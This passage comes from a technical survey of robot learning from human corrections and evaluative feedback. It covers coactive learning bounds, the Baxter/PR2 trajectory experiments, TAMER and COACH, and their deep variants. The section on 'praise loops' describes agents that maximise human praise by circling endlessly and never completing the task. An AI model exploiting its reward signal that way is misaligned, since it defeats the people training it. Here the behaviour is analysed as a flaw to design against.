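(ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T).

Here w* is the teacher's true weight vector, ‖w*‖ is its length, and R is an upper limit on the length of any trajectory's feature vector. With no slack, the average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

The proof first limits how long the robot's weight vector can become. Write d_t = φ(ȳ_t) − φ(y_t) for the update in round t. The squared length of the weights after that update is

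‖w_t + d_t‖² = ‖w_t‖² + 2 w_t · d_t + ‖d_t‖².

The middle term cannot be positive, because the robot proposed the trajectory that scores highest under w_t and the teacher's alternative therefore scores no higher. The last term is at most 4R², because neither feature vector is longer than R. The weights start at zero, so after T rounds their squared length is at most 4R²T, and their length is at most 2R√T.

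Next, take the dot product of the final weights with the teacher's. The final weights are the sum of all the updates, so

w* · w_{T+1} = Σ w* · d_t = Σ (U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t)),

which is the total improvement the teacher has made over all rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The total improvement is therefore at most ‖w*‖ × 2R√T.

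The definition of α-informative feedback now turns improvements into regret. Each improvement is at least α times that round's regret, minus the slack. Substituting this gives

α Σ (U(y*_t) − U(y_t)) − Σ ξ_t ≤ 2R‖w*‖√T.

Moving the slack to the right-hand side and dividing by αT gives the bound. If the teacher could keep improving the robot's proposals by a fixed amount, the total improvement would grow in proportion to T. It can grow only in proportion to √T, so the room for improvement must run out.

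In the cup example, R and ‖w*‖ are both √2 and α is 0.5, so the bound is 8/√T. After 100 rounds that is 0.8 per round, while the actual average is 0.03. The formula is more useful for showing that the bound does not depend on the number of possible trajectories, unlike the Banditron's bound, which grows with the number of actions.

Slack can come from a teacher who stops too early as well as from one who makes mistakes. Suppose the teacher thinks H is good enough and accepts it in every round. With α = 0.5, each acceptance has a slack of 0.5, so the first term of the bound is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which equals the regret of always carrying the cup high.

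No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a case with T tasks, each with its own feature and two possible answers, +1 and −1. Whatever the learner answers, the true weights turn out to favour the opposite answer by 2/√T. The user returns the best answer every time, but this does not help the learner because no later task uses the same feature. The average regret is therefore 2/√T, which matches the upper bound because R, ‖w*‖ and α all equal 1 in this case. The construction needs as many features as tasks, so it does not rule out faster learning by a robot that reuses a few features.

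The learner can also save up corrections and update once every m rounds, which multiplies the second term by √m. For minimising a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) show in *Coactive Learning* that a more elaborate algorithm reaches a rate of log T/T.

In the 2012 experiments on search rankings, simulated users with α = 0.1 produced more regret than users with α = 1, but much less than ten times as much, because a user who has to close only a tenth of the gap will often close more. When the feedback came from relevance ratings that no linear score could fit, regret levelled off above zero, as the slack term implies. Real feedback may be even harder to learn from. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013) reports that these algorithms can become unstable when the feedback is noisy and biased, and proposes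 slightly altering what the user sees.

### Teaching Baxter and PR2

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to Baxter, a two-armed robot that moved groceries across a checkout counter. The longer article by Jain and colleagues added household tasks on a second robot, PR2. Their Trajectory Preference Perceptron uses the update above. The new work was mostly on how users give corrections and which features describe a movement.

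The person first watches the proposed movement in a simulator, since an untrained robot might do something dangerous. There are then three ways to correct it:

- **Re-ranking.** The person looks through the robot's candidate trajectories in order of their predicted scores and clicks the first one that is better than the top one.
- **Zero-G.** Baxter's motors cancel the weight of its arm, and the person moves the arm by hand to correct one point on the path.
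- **Interactive.** PR2's arm does not allow this, so the person drags the point to a new position on a screen.

Re-ranking is closest to binary feedback, because the person in effect answers "is this one better?" for each candidate until the answer is yes. It fails if the robot has already ranked the candidates correctly but all of them are bad. The person then has to move a point on the path.

A trajectory's score has two parts. The first covers the object the robot is carrying and the objects it passes. Each object has labels such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. The robot learns separate weights for each pair of labels, so it can learn to keep liquids away from electronics without learning to keep them away from everything. Four features describe each nearby object, namely the distance to a collision in each of three directions and whether the object is directly underneath.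 The six labels form 36 pairs, and four weights per pair gives 144 weights. The second part has 75 features, with 27 for the arm's posture, 28 for how the carried object tilts and shakes, and 20 for its distance from surfaces and from the goal. The researchers supplied the object labels and assumed that the robot knew its surroundings completely.

The robot can't compare all possible trajectories, so it samples some with a planner that grows random collision-free paths, and proposes the one with the highest score. The proof above assumes that the proposal has the highest score of all possible trajectories. If a person moves the arm onto a path that the planner never sampled, that path may already score higher than the robot's proposal, and the weights can grow faster than the bound in the proof.

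For the main comparison, experts rated 1,300 checkout trajectories and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5. The table shows the rating of each algorithm's top choice divided by the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. The algorithms had no earlier training. "Near people" covers tasks such as moving a knife or a hot drink close to someone.

| Algorithm | Checkout, all | Checkout, near people | Household, all | Household, near people |
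|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Manual | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| MMP-online | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trajectory Preference Perceptron | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Geometric only avoids collisions, and Manual adds hand-written rules such as keeping a glass upright. The comparison with MMP-online is the most relevant to coactive learning, because MMP-online receives the same corrections but treats each one as the best possible trajectory. In the cup example, it would learn from round 1 that H is better than L and from round 2 that L is better than H. Such contradictions accumulate in its training data. The preference perceptron avoids them because it learns only that H is better than T and L is better than H.

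Jain and colleagues also trained an algorithm on the experts' ratings, which would be impractical to collect for every new task. It started ahead on unfamiliar tasks, but the Trajectory Preference Perceptron overtook it after about five corrections on average. Only the Perceptron adapted to the new task, so the result shows the value of a few corrections on the spot more than it shows that corrections are better than ratings. Fewer features also worked well. In the 2013 tests, each of the four groups of features beat the hand-written rules when used alone, and the group for tilting and shaking scored 0.86, close to the 0.89 for all four together.

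Five students who had no part in the research then trained Baxter on ten checkout tasks, and two trained PR2 on household tasks. They corrected the robot until they were satisfied with its top choice. On Baxter, each task took 5.5 minutes, with about three re-rankings and two zero-G corrections. People relied more on zero-G for the harder tasks.

The students also rated the results from 1 to 5. The five Baxter users gave an average of 3.8 to trajectories they had trained themselves and about 3.6 to those that others had trained. Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 between a user's two ratings and take it as a sign that preferences varied a little from person to person. But that average ignores the direction of the difference, and two of the five users preferred the trajectories that others had trained. With so few users, the study gives little evidence that the robot learned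 anyone's personal taste. The self-rating of 3.8 also suggests that people, like the teacher who accepts H in the example, stop correcting well before the robot's movement is the best they can imagine.

### Keeping track of what the robot does not know

The preference perceptron produces a single set of weights and doesn't indicate which ones are reliable. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop. If the push also moves the arm away from a nearby table, the perceptron lowers the weights for both, and the robot will avoid the table too, even if the person wants it to cross there.

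Their solution is a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the teacher's weights, and each correction is a measurement. The update keeps its form but gains a factor K:

w ← w + K (φ(ȳ) − φ(y))

With many features K is a matrix, but one feature is enough to show how it works. Let P be the variance of the robot's estimate, N the variance of the noise in the corrections, and H the amount by which the feature changes along the best trajectory when its weight changes slightly. If the teacher's weights stay constant, then

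K = PH / (H²P + N),

and after the correction P shrinks to (1 − KH)P. With P, H and N all equal to 1, K is 1/2 and the variance falls to 1/2. At the next correction K is 1/3 and the variance falls to 1/3, so the robot changes its mind less as it becomes more certain. If the laptop is too far from the path to affect it, H is 0. Then K is 0 too, and the robot learns nothing about laptops and remains as uncertain as before.

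The robot can calculate the new variance before the person makes a correction, so it can choose a starting position or a virtual scene in which a correction would reduce its uncertainty the most. For example, when it is unsure about tables, it can pass close to the table. Once the corrections have ended, it can plan cautiously by considering its best estimate of the weights along with others one standard deviation away in each direction, and planning for the least favourable set.

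This approach assumes that a correction is an attempt at the best trajectory, with errors that average out, while the coactive learning perceptron requires only that the correction be an improvement. Losey and O'Malley tested what happens when the stronger assumption fails by simulating a person who corrects only the worst point on the path. In 48 scenes with a laptop and a table, the filter still estimated the weights more accurately than the perceptron and had less regret. Choosing the scenes helped further, especially when the robot already had a good estimate of one of the two weights. They did not test it with people.

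Recent work suggests that improving how a robot learns from corrections is sometimes not enough. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, taught simulated robots to avoid a laptop that had a harmless cup next to it. From examples in which the arm moved away from the pair, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered. When they instead kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop, one of the models learned the right rule. The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so other people may find this way of teaching less natural. Corrections also cannot help with a feature that is missing from the robot's list. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) addresses this by letting the user criticise an example, so the learner does not need the full list in advance.

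The best evidence on how people correct robots comes from 120 participants who supervised an arm as it picked up and placed objects. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 of the participants' corrections to train a model to score each corrected motion above the motion it replaced, then used the scores to infer the goal of the task. The lowest mismatch with linear scores was 1.57, where zero is perfect, while a small neural network reached 0.07. This is a reason for caution because the regret proof depends on linear scores, although a linear score might have done better with other features. The paper did not use the learned scores to control a robot.

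They also found that the timing of a correction is informative. A model built on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in predicted the moment of intervention with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a model trained only on the corrections.

### Feedback as a stream of losses

Some people would rather tell a robot to "stay away from the doors" than move its arm. Schmittle and colleagues extend coactive learning to any feedback that the designer can translate into a loss, which assigns a penalty to each action the robot could have taken. The robot can't observe the teacher's true cost c_t(a), so after each piece of feedback it constructs a substitute p_t(a), called a pseudo-loss, and uses an online learning algorithm to keep the sum of these pseudo-losses low.

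Let a_t be the robot's action, a*_t the teacher's favourite, and â_t the action with the lowest pseudo-loss. The method rests on two assumptions:

p_t(a_t) − p_t(â_t) ≥ c_t(a_t) − c_t(â_t)

c_t(a_t) − c_t(â_t) ≥ α (c_t(a_t) − c_t(a*_t))

The first inequality requires the pseudo-loss to penalise the robot's action, relative to â_t, at least as heavily as the teacher would. A designer can usually ensure this by making the penalties large. The second is the α-informative condition again, without slack, and requires the action that looks best under the pseudo-loss to actually improve on what the robot did.

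The pseudo-loss is awkward to minimise over the robot's weights, so Schmittle and colleagues replace it with a convex upper bound, the generalised hinge loss:

ℓ_t(w) = max over a of [ p_t(a) + w · (φ(a) − φ(â_t)) ]

(The paper prints the last difference the other way round, which suits a robot that minimises w · φ, although the policy it describes maximises it.) A standard online algorithm keeps the sum of these losses within a multiple of √T of the sum for the best fixed weights. If the best fixed weights have a total loss near zero, and the lowest pseudo-loss in each round is zero, the two assumptions link up:

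α Σ (c_t(a_t) − c_t(a*_t)) ≤ Σ (c_t(a_t) − c_t(â_t)) ≤ Σ p_t(a_t) ≤ a multiple of √T

Dividing by α gives a total regret of at most 1/α times a multiple of √T, the same rate as for coactive learning.

The third assumption, the condition on the best fixed weights, is easy to break. Suppose the pseudo-loss is 0 for the action the teacher returns and 100 for every other action. After a correction from T to H, a zero loss requires weights that put H at least 100 points above L. After a correction from H to L, it requires the reverse. The robot can tolerate a few contradictions like this, but if they occur in a fixed share of rounds, the best total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the bound is useless. Schmittle and colleagues acknowledge that their version of coactive learning breaks this condition, and return to the original proof to recover the √T rate.

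They tested the method in simulation on a small racing car that had to follow a set path through three houses. At each step the car chose among 64 paths, each a metre long. Three programmed teachers had different wishes: to avoid doors, to avoid stairs and keep right, or to avoid chairs and stairs. A teacher intervened whenever the car's choice cost at least one point more than the best one, and gave one of three kinds of feedback:

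- **Action.** The teacher gives the best of the 64 paths.
- **Preference.** The teacher chooses between the car's path and a random one.
- **Semantic.** The teacher in effect says "avoid doors" or "stay on the path", and every option that follows this advice better than the car's choice gets a loss of zero.

With the teacher who avoided doors, the loss fell to nearly zero within 5,000 steps for all three kinds of feedback. With the other two teachers, the loss stopped falling earlier because they were satisfied too soon and stopped intervening. Action feedback always needed the fewest corrections. Neither of the two weaker kinds was consistently better.

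The researchers then added random noise to the teacher's costs, which affected the feedback and its timing. As the noise increased, the car needed more corrections and ended with a higher loss. It still drove well when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, but at 2 it ignored the doors and followed the path.

The teacher's threshold for intervening had a similar effect. Correcting every deviation gave the lowest loss but required the most corrections. With high thresholds, the car followed the line without responding to the stairs or chairs. Schmittle and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.25 to 0.5 for this task. But a human teacher can't set a threshold to a number, and these experiments had no human teachers.

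### Whether a bare "wrong" is enough

Schmittle and colleagues did not test right-or-wrong feedback, but their assumptions show what would happen. The obvious pseudo-loss for "wrong" is 1 for the action the robot tried and 0 for all the others. In the cup example with true weights (1, 1), the teacher's costs are 0 for L, 1 for H and 2 for T. If the robot tries H and the teacher says "wrong", L and T tie for the lowest pseudo-loss. If the robot then picks L, the cost falls from 1 to 0, which closes the whole gap. If it picks T, the cost rises from 1 to 2, and the α-informative condition becomes −1 ≥ α, which no positive α satisfies.

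Larger penalties don't help, because the problem is the direction of the change, not its size. A bare "wrong" is certain to meet the condition only if every untried action is better than the one the robot tried, as when there are only two actions or the robot has just tried the worst one. The preference feedback in the racing-car experiments has a related weakness. If the random path is worse than the car's own, the teacher prefers the car's path, which may still be far from the best.

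The robot could instead pick one of the untried actions at random and treat it as the teacher's correction. Expected α-informative feedback requires an improvement only on average. After "wrong" for T, the average cost of L and H is 0.5, so the expected gain is 1.5 of a possible 2 points and α is 0.75. After "wrong" for H, the average cost of L and T is 1, the same as for H, so the expected gain is zero. The feedback therefore helps the robot improve on T, the worst carry, but not on H, the second-best.

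If all wrong actions are equally bad, as in the classification model, this method works in principle. A random choice among the other k − 1 actions is right with probability α = 1/(k − 1). If the scores are also linear in the features, the preference perceptron's bound applies to the expected regret, but it is k − 1 times as large as it would be if the teacher showed the robot the right action. That factor is 2 for the three carries and 2,186 for the arm with 2,187 possible actions at each step.

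## The judgement as a reward or as a verdict on the current policy

Both approaches so far try to infer a better action from a judgement, but a bare "wrong" rarely identifies one. The robot can instead record the judgement as a number, such as +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and favour the actions that receive higher numbers. In TAMER the number measures how good the action is by a fixed standard, while in COACH it measures how the action compares with what the robot usually does, so the same action can receive +1 early in training and −1 later.

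### TAMER learns to predict the teacher

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The robot keeps a prediction ĥ(s, a) of the signal the teacher will give for action a in state s. At each step it does the following:

1. Read the teacher's signal h for the last action. If the teacher was silent, skip to step 3.
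2. Compute the error h − ĥ(s, a) and move the prediction part of the way towards h.
3. Take the action with the highest prediction in the new state.

Suppose the robot stores one prediction for each carry, starts them all at 0 and halves the prediction's error after each judgement. It tries T, the teacher says "bad", and the prediction for T falls to −0.5. L and H are now tied at 0, so the robot tries one of them next. TAMER can usually do without random exploration because a teacher who keeps rejecting an action pushes its prediction below that of some alternative. But if the robot tries H next and the teacher says "good" to encourage it, the prediction for H rises to 0.5 and the robot keeps choosing H. It will try L only if the teacher later calls H "bad".

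Silence changes nothing because the teacher may have looked away or stopped training.

A fast robot may have taken several more actions by the time the teacher presses a button to judge one. Knox and Stone assume each press refers to one recent action and describe the delay with a probability distribution. An action's credit is the probability that it was the target. In one of their tasks, each action lasted 0.15 seconds, and they assumed the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. The latest action gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The one before gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

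With linear predictions, the robot multiplies each recent action's features by its credit, adds the results to get a blended vector φ̄, and updates its weights:

w ← w + step size × (h − w · φ̄) × φ̄

TAMER doesn't plan beyond the next signal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, so the robot has to estimate future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive teacher has already taken later effects into account, so the robot only needs to find the action with the highest predicted approval. This turns learning from a person into a supervised learning problem, which is much easier. But the teacher then has to guide every step, and the robot learns how to act without learning the goal.

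Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two simulated tasks and found that its advantage was in learning speed rather than final performance. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game. A competing method that also learned during play cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The best methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, 19 people trained the agent. It beat a well-tuned reinforcement learner for about the first five attempts, after which the two performed similarly.

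Nexi was the first physical robot to learn with TAMER, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013). It sensed the position of an object that the teacher could move and learned from the feedback when to turn, move forward or stay still.

### Praise loops

A designer might still want the robot to plan ahead, so that it could find a new route when something blocks the old one. The obvious method, treating the teacher's signals as rewards and maximising their sum, can fail badly.

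Suppose the teacher presses "good" once for each steady step the robot takes with the cup and five times when it puts the cup down, which ends the run. If each press counts as +1, a robot that maximises total reward will never put the cup down, because it can walk in circles and earn +1 per step forever. Designers usually limit the value of distant rewards with a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.5, circling forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the robot does better by finishing, which is worth 5. At 0.8 the two are equal, and at 0.99 circling is worth 100.

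Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops positive circuits. They arise easily because people tend to praise more than they punish. In two earlier experiments with TAMER, 45 of 46 teachers gave more praise than punishment. The 45 included eight whose agents could not clear even ten lines in a game of Tetris.

To see how much harm this does, they took the reward models from 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents and used them to train a planning agent. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top before time ran out. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the same result. The agents were collecting more predicted praise than before, so the planning had worked as intended and the objective was at fault.

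These teachers had trained an agent that did not plan ahead, and might have given different feedback to one that did. To address this, a second experiment had 42 people recruited online train a simulated robot to reach a goal in a small maze, with the discount factor fixed at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1 for each session. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been, so some planning may be harmless. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one loop with net praise. Half of the models from people who had mostly punished the robot contained such a loop.

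The robot has an incentive to loop because praise stops when the run ends. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, removed this incentive by making the task continuous from the robot's point of view. After reaching the goal, the robot went back to the start and could keep earning praise. Performance was then generally high at every discount factor below 1. With a high discount factor, the robot also learned more about where the goal was and depended less on the exact steps it had practised.

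This worked when the robot could recalculate the value of every position in the maze many times a second. A robot in a large environment has to concentrate on situations close to its current one. When Knox and Stone imposed that limit, the excess of praise caused problems again, even in the continuous task.

### Evidence that the teacher's standard moves

TAMER and the planning agents both assume that a given action deserves a particular signal. Knox and Stone already doubted this in 2009 because they suspected that teachers raise their standards as the robot improves. They recommended learning methods that could adapt to such changes. Several studies had also found that people give less feedback as training goes on, although that could just mean they get tired.

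In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues report a study designed to rule out tiredness. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise). In the first two runs, the dog behaved in one of three ways. A bad dog walked through the forbidden area, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third run, every dog took the detour. The table shows how participants rated the first step of that run.

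| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating | Sign that the advantage predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 | positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | negative |

People tended to praise the step if it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. A fixed standard cannot explain this, and neither can tiredness, because everyone rated the same step at the same point in training.

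The results fit the advantage less well than MacGlashan and colleagues suggest. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but it received the lowest mean rating of the three. The difference between its ratings and those from people who had seen a good dog could be chance, but a mean of −18.3 is clearly below zero. People may have been treating anything short of an improvement as bad. They may also have been losing patience, since the dog followed a preset program and ignored all their feedback. The study shows that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but it doesn't establish that the feedback measures the advantage.

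Wang and Fitzgerald's 2026 result on when people step in to correct a robot also suggests that people respond to changes in its behaviour. But taking over the robot's arm is different from pressing "good" or "bad", and the study did not vary how well the robot had behaved beforehand.

### Deriving the COACH update

MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on the idea that the signal estimates the advantage. The robot uses each signal to change its policy directly, without predicting the signal.

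Let θ be the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(a) the probability of action a, and q(a) the total score the robot can expect after taking it. In the cup example, with the original scores, q is 3 for L, 2 for H and 1 for T. The expected score is J = Σ π(a) q(a), and its slope with respect to θ is

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) q(a).

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their slopes sum to 0. Subtracting the policy's average score V from every q(a) therefore changes nothing, and it turns q(a) into the advantage A(a):

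∇J = Σ ∇π(a) A(a) = Σ π(a) × [∇π(a) / π(a)] × A(a).

The last expression is an average over the actions that the robot takes, weighted by how often it takes them. The robot can therefore follow the slope on average by taking an action and moving θ in the direction A(a) ∇π(a)/π(a). It does not know A(a), so COACH uses the teacher's signal f instead:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a) / π(a)

Here α is the step size. Dividing by π(a) is importance weighting, as in the Banditron. For tasks with many steps, the policy gradient theorem gives the same formula, with each state weighted by how often the robot visits it.

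If each carry has its own θ and the policy is a softmax, the probability of a carry is proportional to e^θ. After the robot tries T, the term ∇π(T)/π(T) is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for T's own θ and −0.2 for each of the others. If the teacher says "bad" and the step size is 1, f is −1, so T's θ falls by 0.4 and each of the others rises by 0.2.

| | L | H | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
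| Change in θ | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Probability after | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

TAMER stopped choosing T after one "bad", while COACH made T less likely and raised the probabilities of L and H equally. Praise for a rare action has a bigger effect. If the robot had tried L and heard "good", the probability of L would have risen from 0.20 to 0.47.

COACH can also learn to prefer L to H from a teacher who never compares the two. The policy's average score is 2 plus the probability of L minus the probability of T. The average starts at 1.6, so H, which scores 2, is better than average and earns a "good". Once L becomes more likely than T, the average rises above 2 and the same teacher calls H "bad". Animal trainers deliberately raise the standard in the same way, rewarding a rough attempt at first and later withholding the reward until the animal does better. An earlier version of the COACH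 paper proves that feedback equal to the advantage always follows this pattern when there are three actions of different quality.

A teacher with two buttons gives only the sign of the advantage, not its size. In the cup example, if the teacher gives +1 to carries that are better than average and −1 to those that are worse, the expected change in each θ is π(a) × (f(a) − f̄), where f̄ is the average signal. This is never negative for a better-than-average carry or positive for a worse one, so small steps improve the policy. Their direction is less accurate than it would be with exact advantages, though. The expected changes are +0.24 for L, +0.24 for H and −0.48 for T, whereas exact advantages would give +0.28, +0.08 and −0.36. In a neural network, where one weight affects many situations, the signs alone do not guarantee improvement.

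COACH is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the teacher's signal equals the advantage on average. Adding the same amount to the signal for every action in a state does not affect this guarantee. But to give such a signal, the teacher would need to know the robot's policy and what each action leads to. In practice, the teacher has to estimate the policy by watching the robot.

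COACH spreads credit over earlier actions with an eligibility trace, a running sum of ∇π(a)/π(a) terms. At each step the robot multiplies the old sum by λ, which is below 1, and adds the new term, so older actions count for less. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH converges when the signal is the exact advantage. Under the current policy, the advantages of later actions average zero whatever the robot did before. The credit the trace passes back to earlier actions therefore cancels out on average and adds only noise. Credit from ordinary rewards does not cancel out, because an earlier action may well have caused a later reward.

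### COACH and TAMER on a grid and a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then used simulated teachers to test COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a larger version of the dog's grid. They ran each combination of algorithm and teacher 99 times.

| Simulated teacher | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only the goal and penalises forbidden squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
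| Also praises every correct move | Fell into praise loops | Best | Nearly as good |
| Gives the exact advantage | Struggled for most of training | 29 percent of runs never improved | Best |

COACH performed better with feedback based on a fixed standard than TAMER did with feedback based on a changing one. This favours COACH if the designer doesn't know which kind of teacher the robot will have.

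However, this test used a simplified TAMER that added each signal to a running total for the action instead of correcting a prediction. The two methods can behave very differently when praise fades. Suppose a teacher gives the exact advantage in the cup example, and the robot has learned to predict +1.4 for L and +0.4 for H. As L becomes a habit, its advantage falls towards zero. The original TAMER lowers its prediction for L accordingly, and once that drops below 0.4, the robot goes back to H. A running total for L would not have fallen. So the 29 percent does not show how often the original algorithm would have failed.

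The physical test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds. A researcher trained it with a game controller that could send +1, −1 or +4. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple responses to a ball, such as following it or backing away. For the fourth, the researcher trained the robot's responses to a ball and a cylinder separately, and the robot combined them to travel back and forth. For the fifth, the researcher taught the robot to follow the ball, led it to the cylinder with the ball, and then rewarded the whole sequence with a +4. The robot later went to the cylinder without the ball.

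TAMER learned the three simple behaviours and failed at the other two. Its failure with the ball as a lure had more to do with its short window for assigning credit than with how it interprets praise. For the +4 button, COACH used a trace with λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to halve, so one press rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session. TAMER could credit only actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds old, and a version with a longer window might have done better.

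On the back-and-forth task, TAMER failed because it forgot what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. The researchers reproduced the forgetting in a simpler case. They taught the robot to stay still near the ball with many quick presses, which added up to a large signal, and to move forward near the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they praised it with a single press, it drove off.

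Suppose the robot predicts 5 for staying and 4 for moving forward, and corrects half of each error. If the trainer responds to staying with a single positive press, worth 1, the prediction for staying falls from 5 to 3, below the prediction for moving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

This failure depends on signals of different sizes. If the teacher can give only one +1 or −1 per action and the robot stores a separate prediction for each action, no prediction can exceed 1, so a "good" can never lower it. TAMER would therefore have avoided this failure with a strictly binary interface.

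The robot experiment supports COACH less directly than the grid test does. The only teacher was one of COACH's designers, who deliberately varied the feedback in the way COACH assumes. The researchers also used a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the slope of the policy, so the derivation above doesn't quite apply to it.

### Deep TAMER and Deep COACH

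Neither original algorithm could learn from raw images, because both used linear functions of hand-designed features. Two later projects replaced these functions with neural networks.

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used the Atari game Bowling, on which reinforcement learning algorithms scored only 35 to 70 out of 270 after days of training. They first trained a network, without human feedback, to compress the game screens to 100 numbers, so that the part that learned from the teacher was small enough to train quickly. The agent also stored every signal from the teacher and learned from the stored signals again every 10 steps, while new signals arrived only about every 25 steps.

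Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals. The average agent overtook the average trainer after 7 minutes and had passed a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine agents played better than their own trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. These results show that people can train an agent to outperform them, but they come from a single game with four possible actions and an obvious result after every throw.

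Teachers often waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback came 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that decided the throw. One of the delay distributions that Knox and Stone had proposed gives actions more than 2 seconds old less than 1 percent of the credit. Spreading the credit evenly over delays of up to 4 seconds gives those actions about half, and it produced better agents. A teacher who waits for the pins is also judging the outcome rather than the movement, so the feedback is closer to an ordinary delayed reward than TAMER assumes.

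Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did the same for COACH in Minecraft. Two of the researchers trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Training for each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. The original COACH failed at both tasks. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block, although Deep TAMER needed many more signals before its behaviour changed. On the patrol, Deep COACH kept moving around the room, while Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes permanently lost the behaviour it had learned.

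The teachers gave Deep COACH mostly negative signals at first and almost none once it performed well. This pattern fits the advantage view, but these teachers knew the theory. It also differs from the heavy praise that Knox and Stone observed, so the bias towards praise may depend on the teacher and the algorithm. The researchers ran only five trials of the first task and three of the second, and left tests with ordinary users to later work.

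Some of the changes that made Deep COACH practical also weakened its link to the theory. The derivation requires the agent to choose actions at random according to its policy, but the agent always took its most likely action because random actions confused the teachers. Like Deep TAMER, it stored old signals and learned from them repeatedly. This makes sense for TAMER, which assumes that the teacher's standard is fixed. But if "good" means "better than what you usually do", an old "good" can become wrong as the robot improves. In the cup example, an early "good" for H would keep making H more likely after the robot had learned to prefer L. Arumugam and colleagues adjusted for changes in how often the agent chose each action, but not for changes in the teacher's standard.

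The VLA training by Amin and colleagues, described earlier, also uses the advantage but computes it from the outcomes of whole runs. This avoids the assumption that a person's judgement of "good" measures the advantage, but doesn't test it.

### How to tell the two views apart

The basic test is to show people the same action from robots with different habits. One robot usually tilts the cup, another usually carries it high, and a third usually carries it low and level. Each carries it high once. Teachers with a fixed standard would rate that carry the same in all three cases. Teachers who judge the advantage would praise the first robot, give the second a neutral rating, and criticise the third. The dog study used this kind of test, and feedback in the middle case was negative instead of neutral. With only two buttons and no option to stay silent, the study could not have distinguished negative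 feedback from neutral.

The test also needs to separate the robot's current habit from its history. Two robots could both have carried the cup high for many runs, though one used to tilt it and the other used to carry it low and level. For both, the advantage of another high carry is zero. If people still praise the first and criticise the second, they are judging progress since the start of training, and neither TAMER nor COACH is based on that assumption. The dog changed its behaviour only in the last run, so the study could not show whether people were responding to its habit or to the change.

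If people praise a good carry less and less, a separate test is needed to find out why. The robot could go back to tilting the cup for a while and then carry it well again. Praise should return if it had faded because the good carry was no longer an improvement, but stay low if people had become tired.

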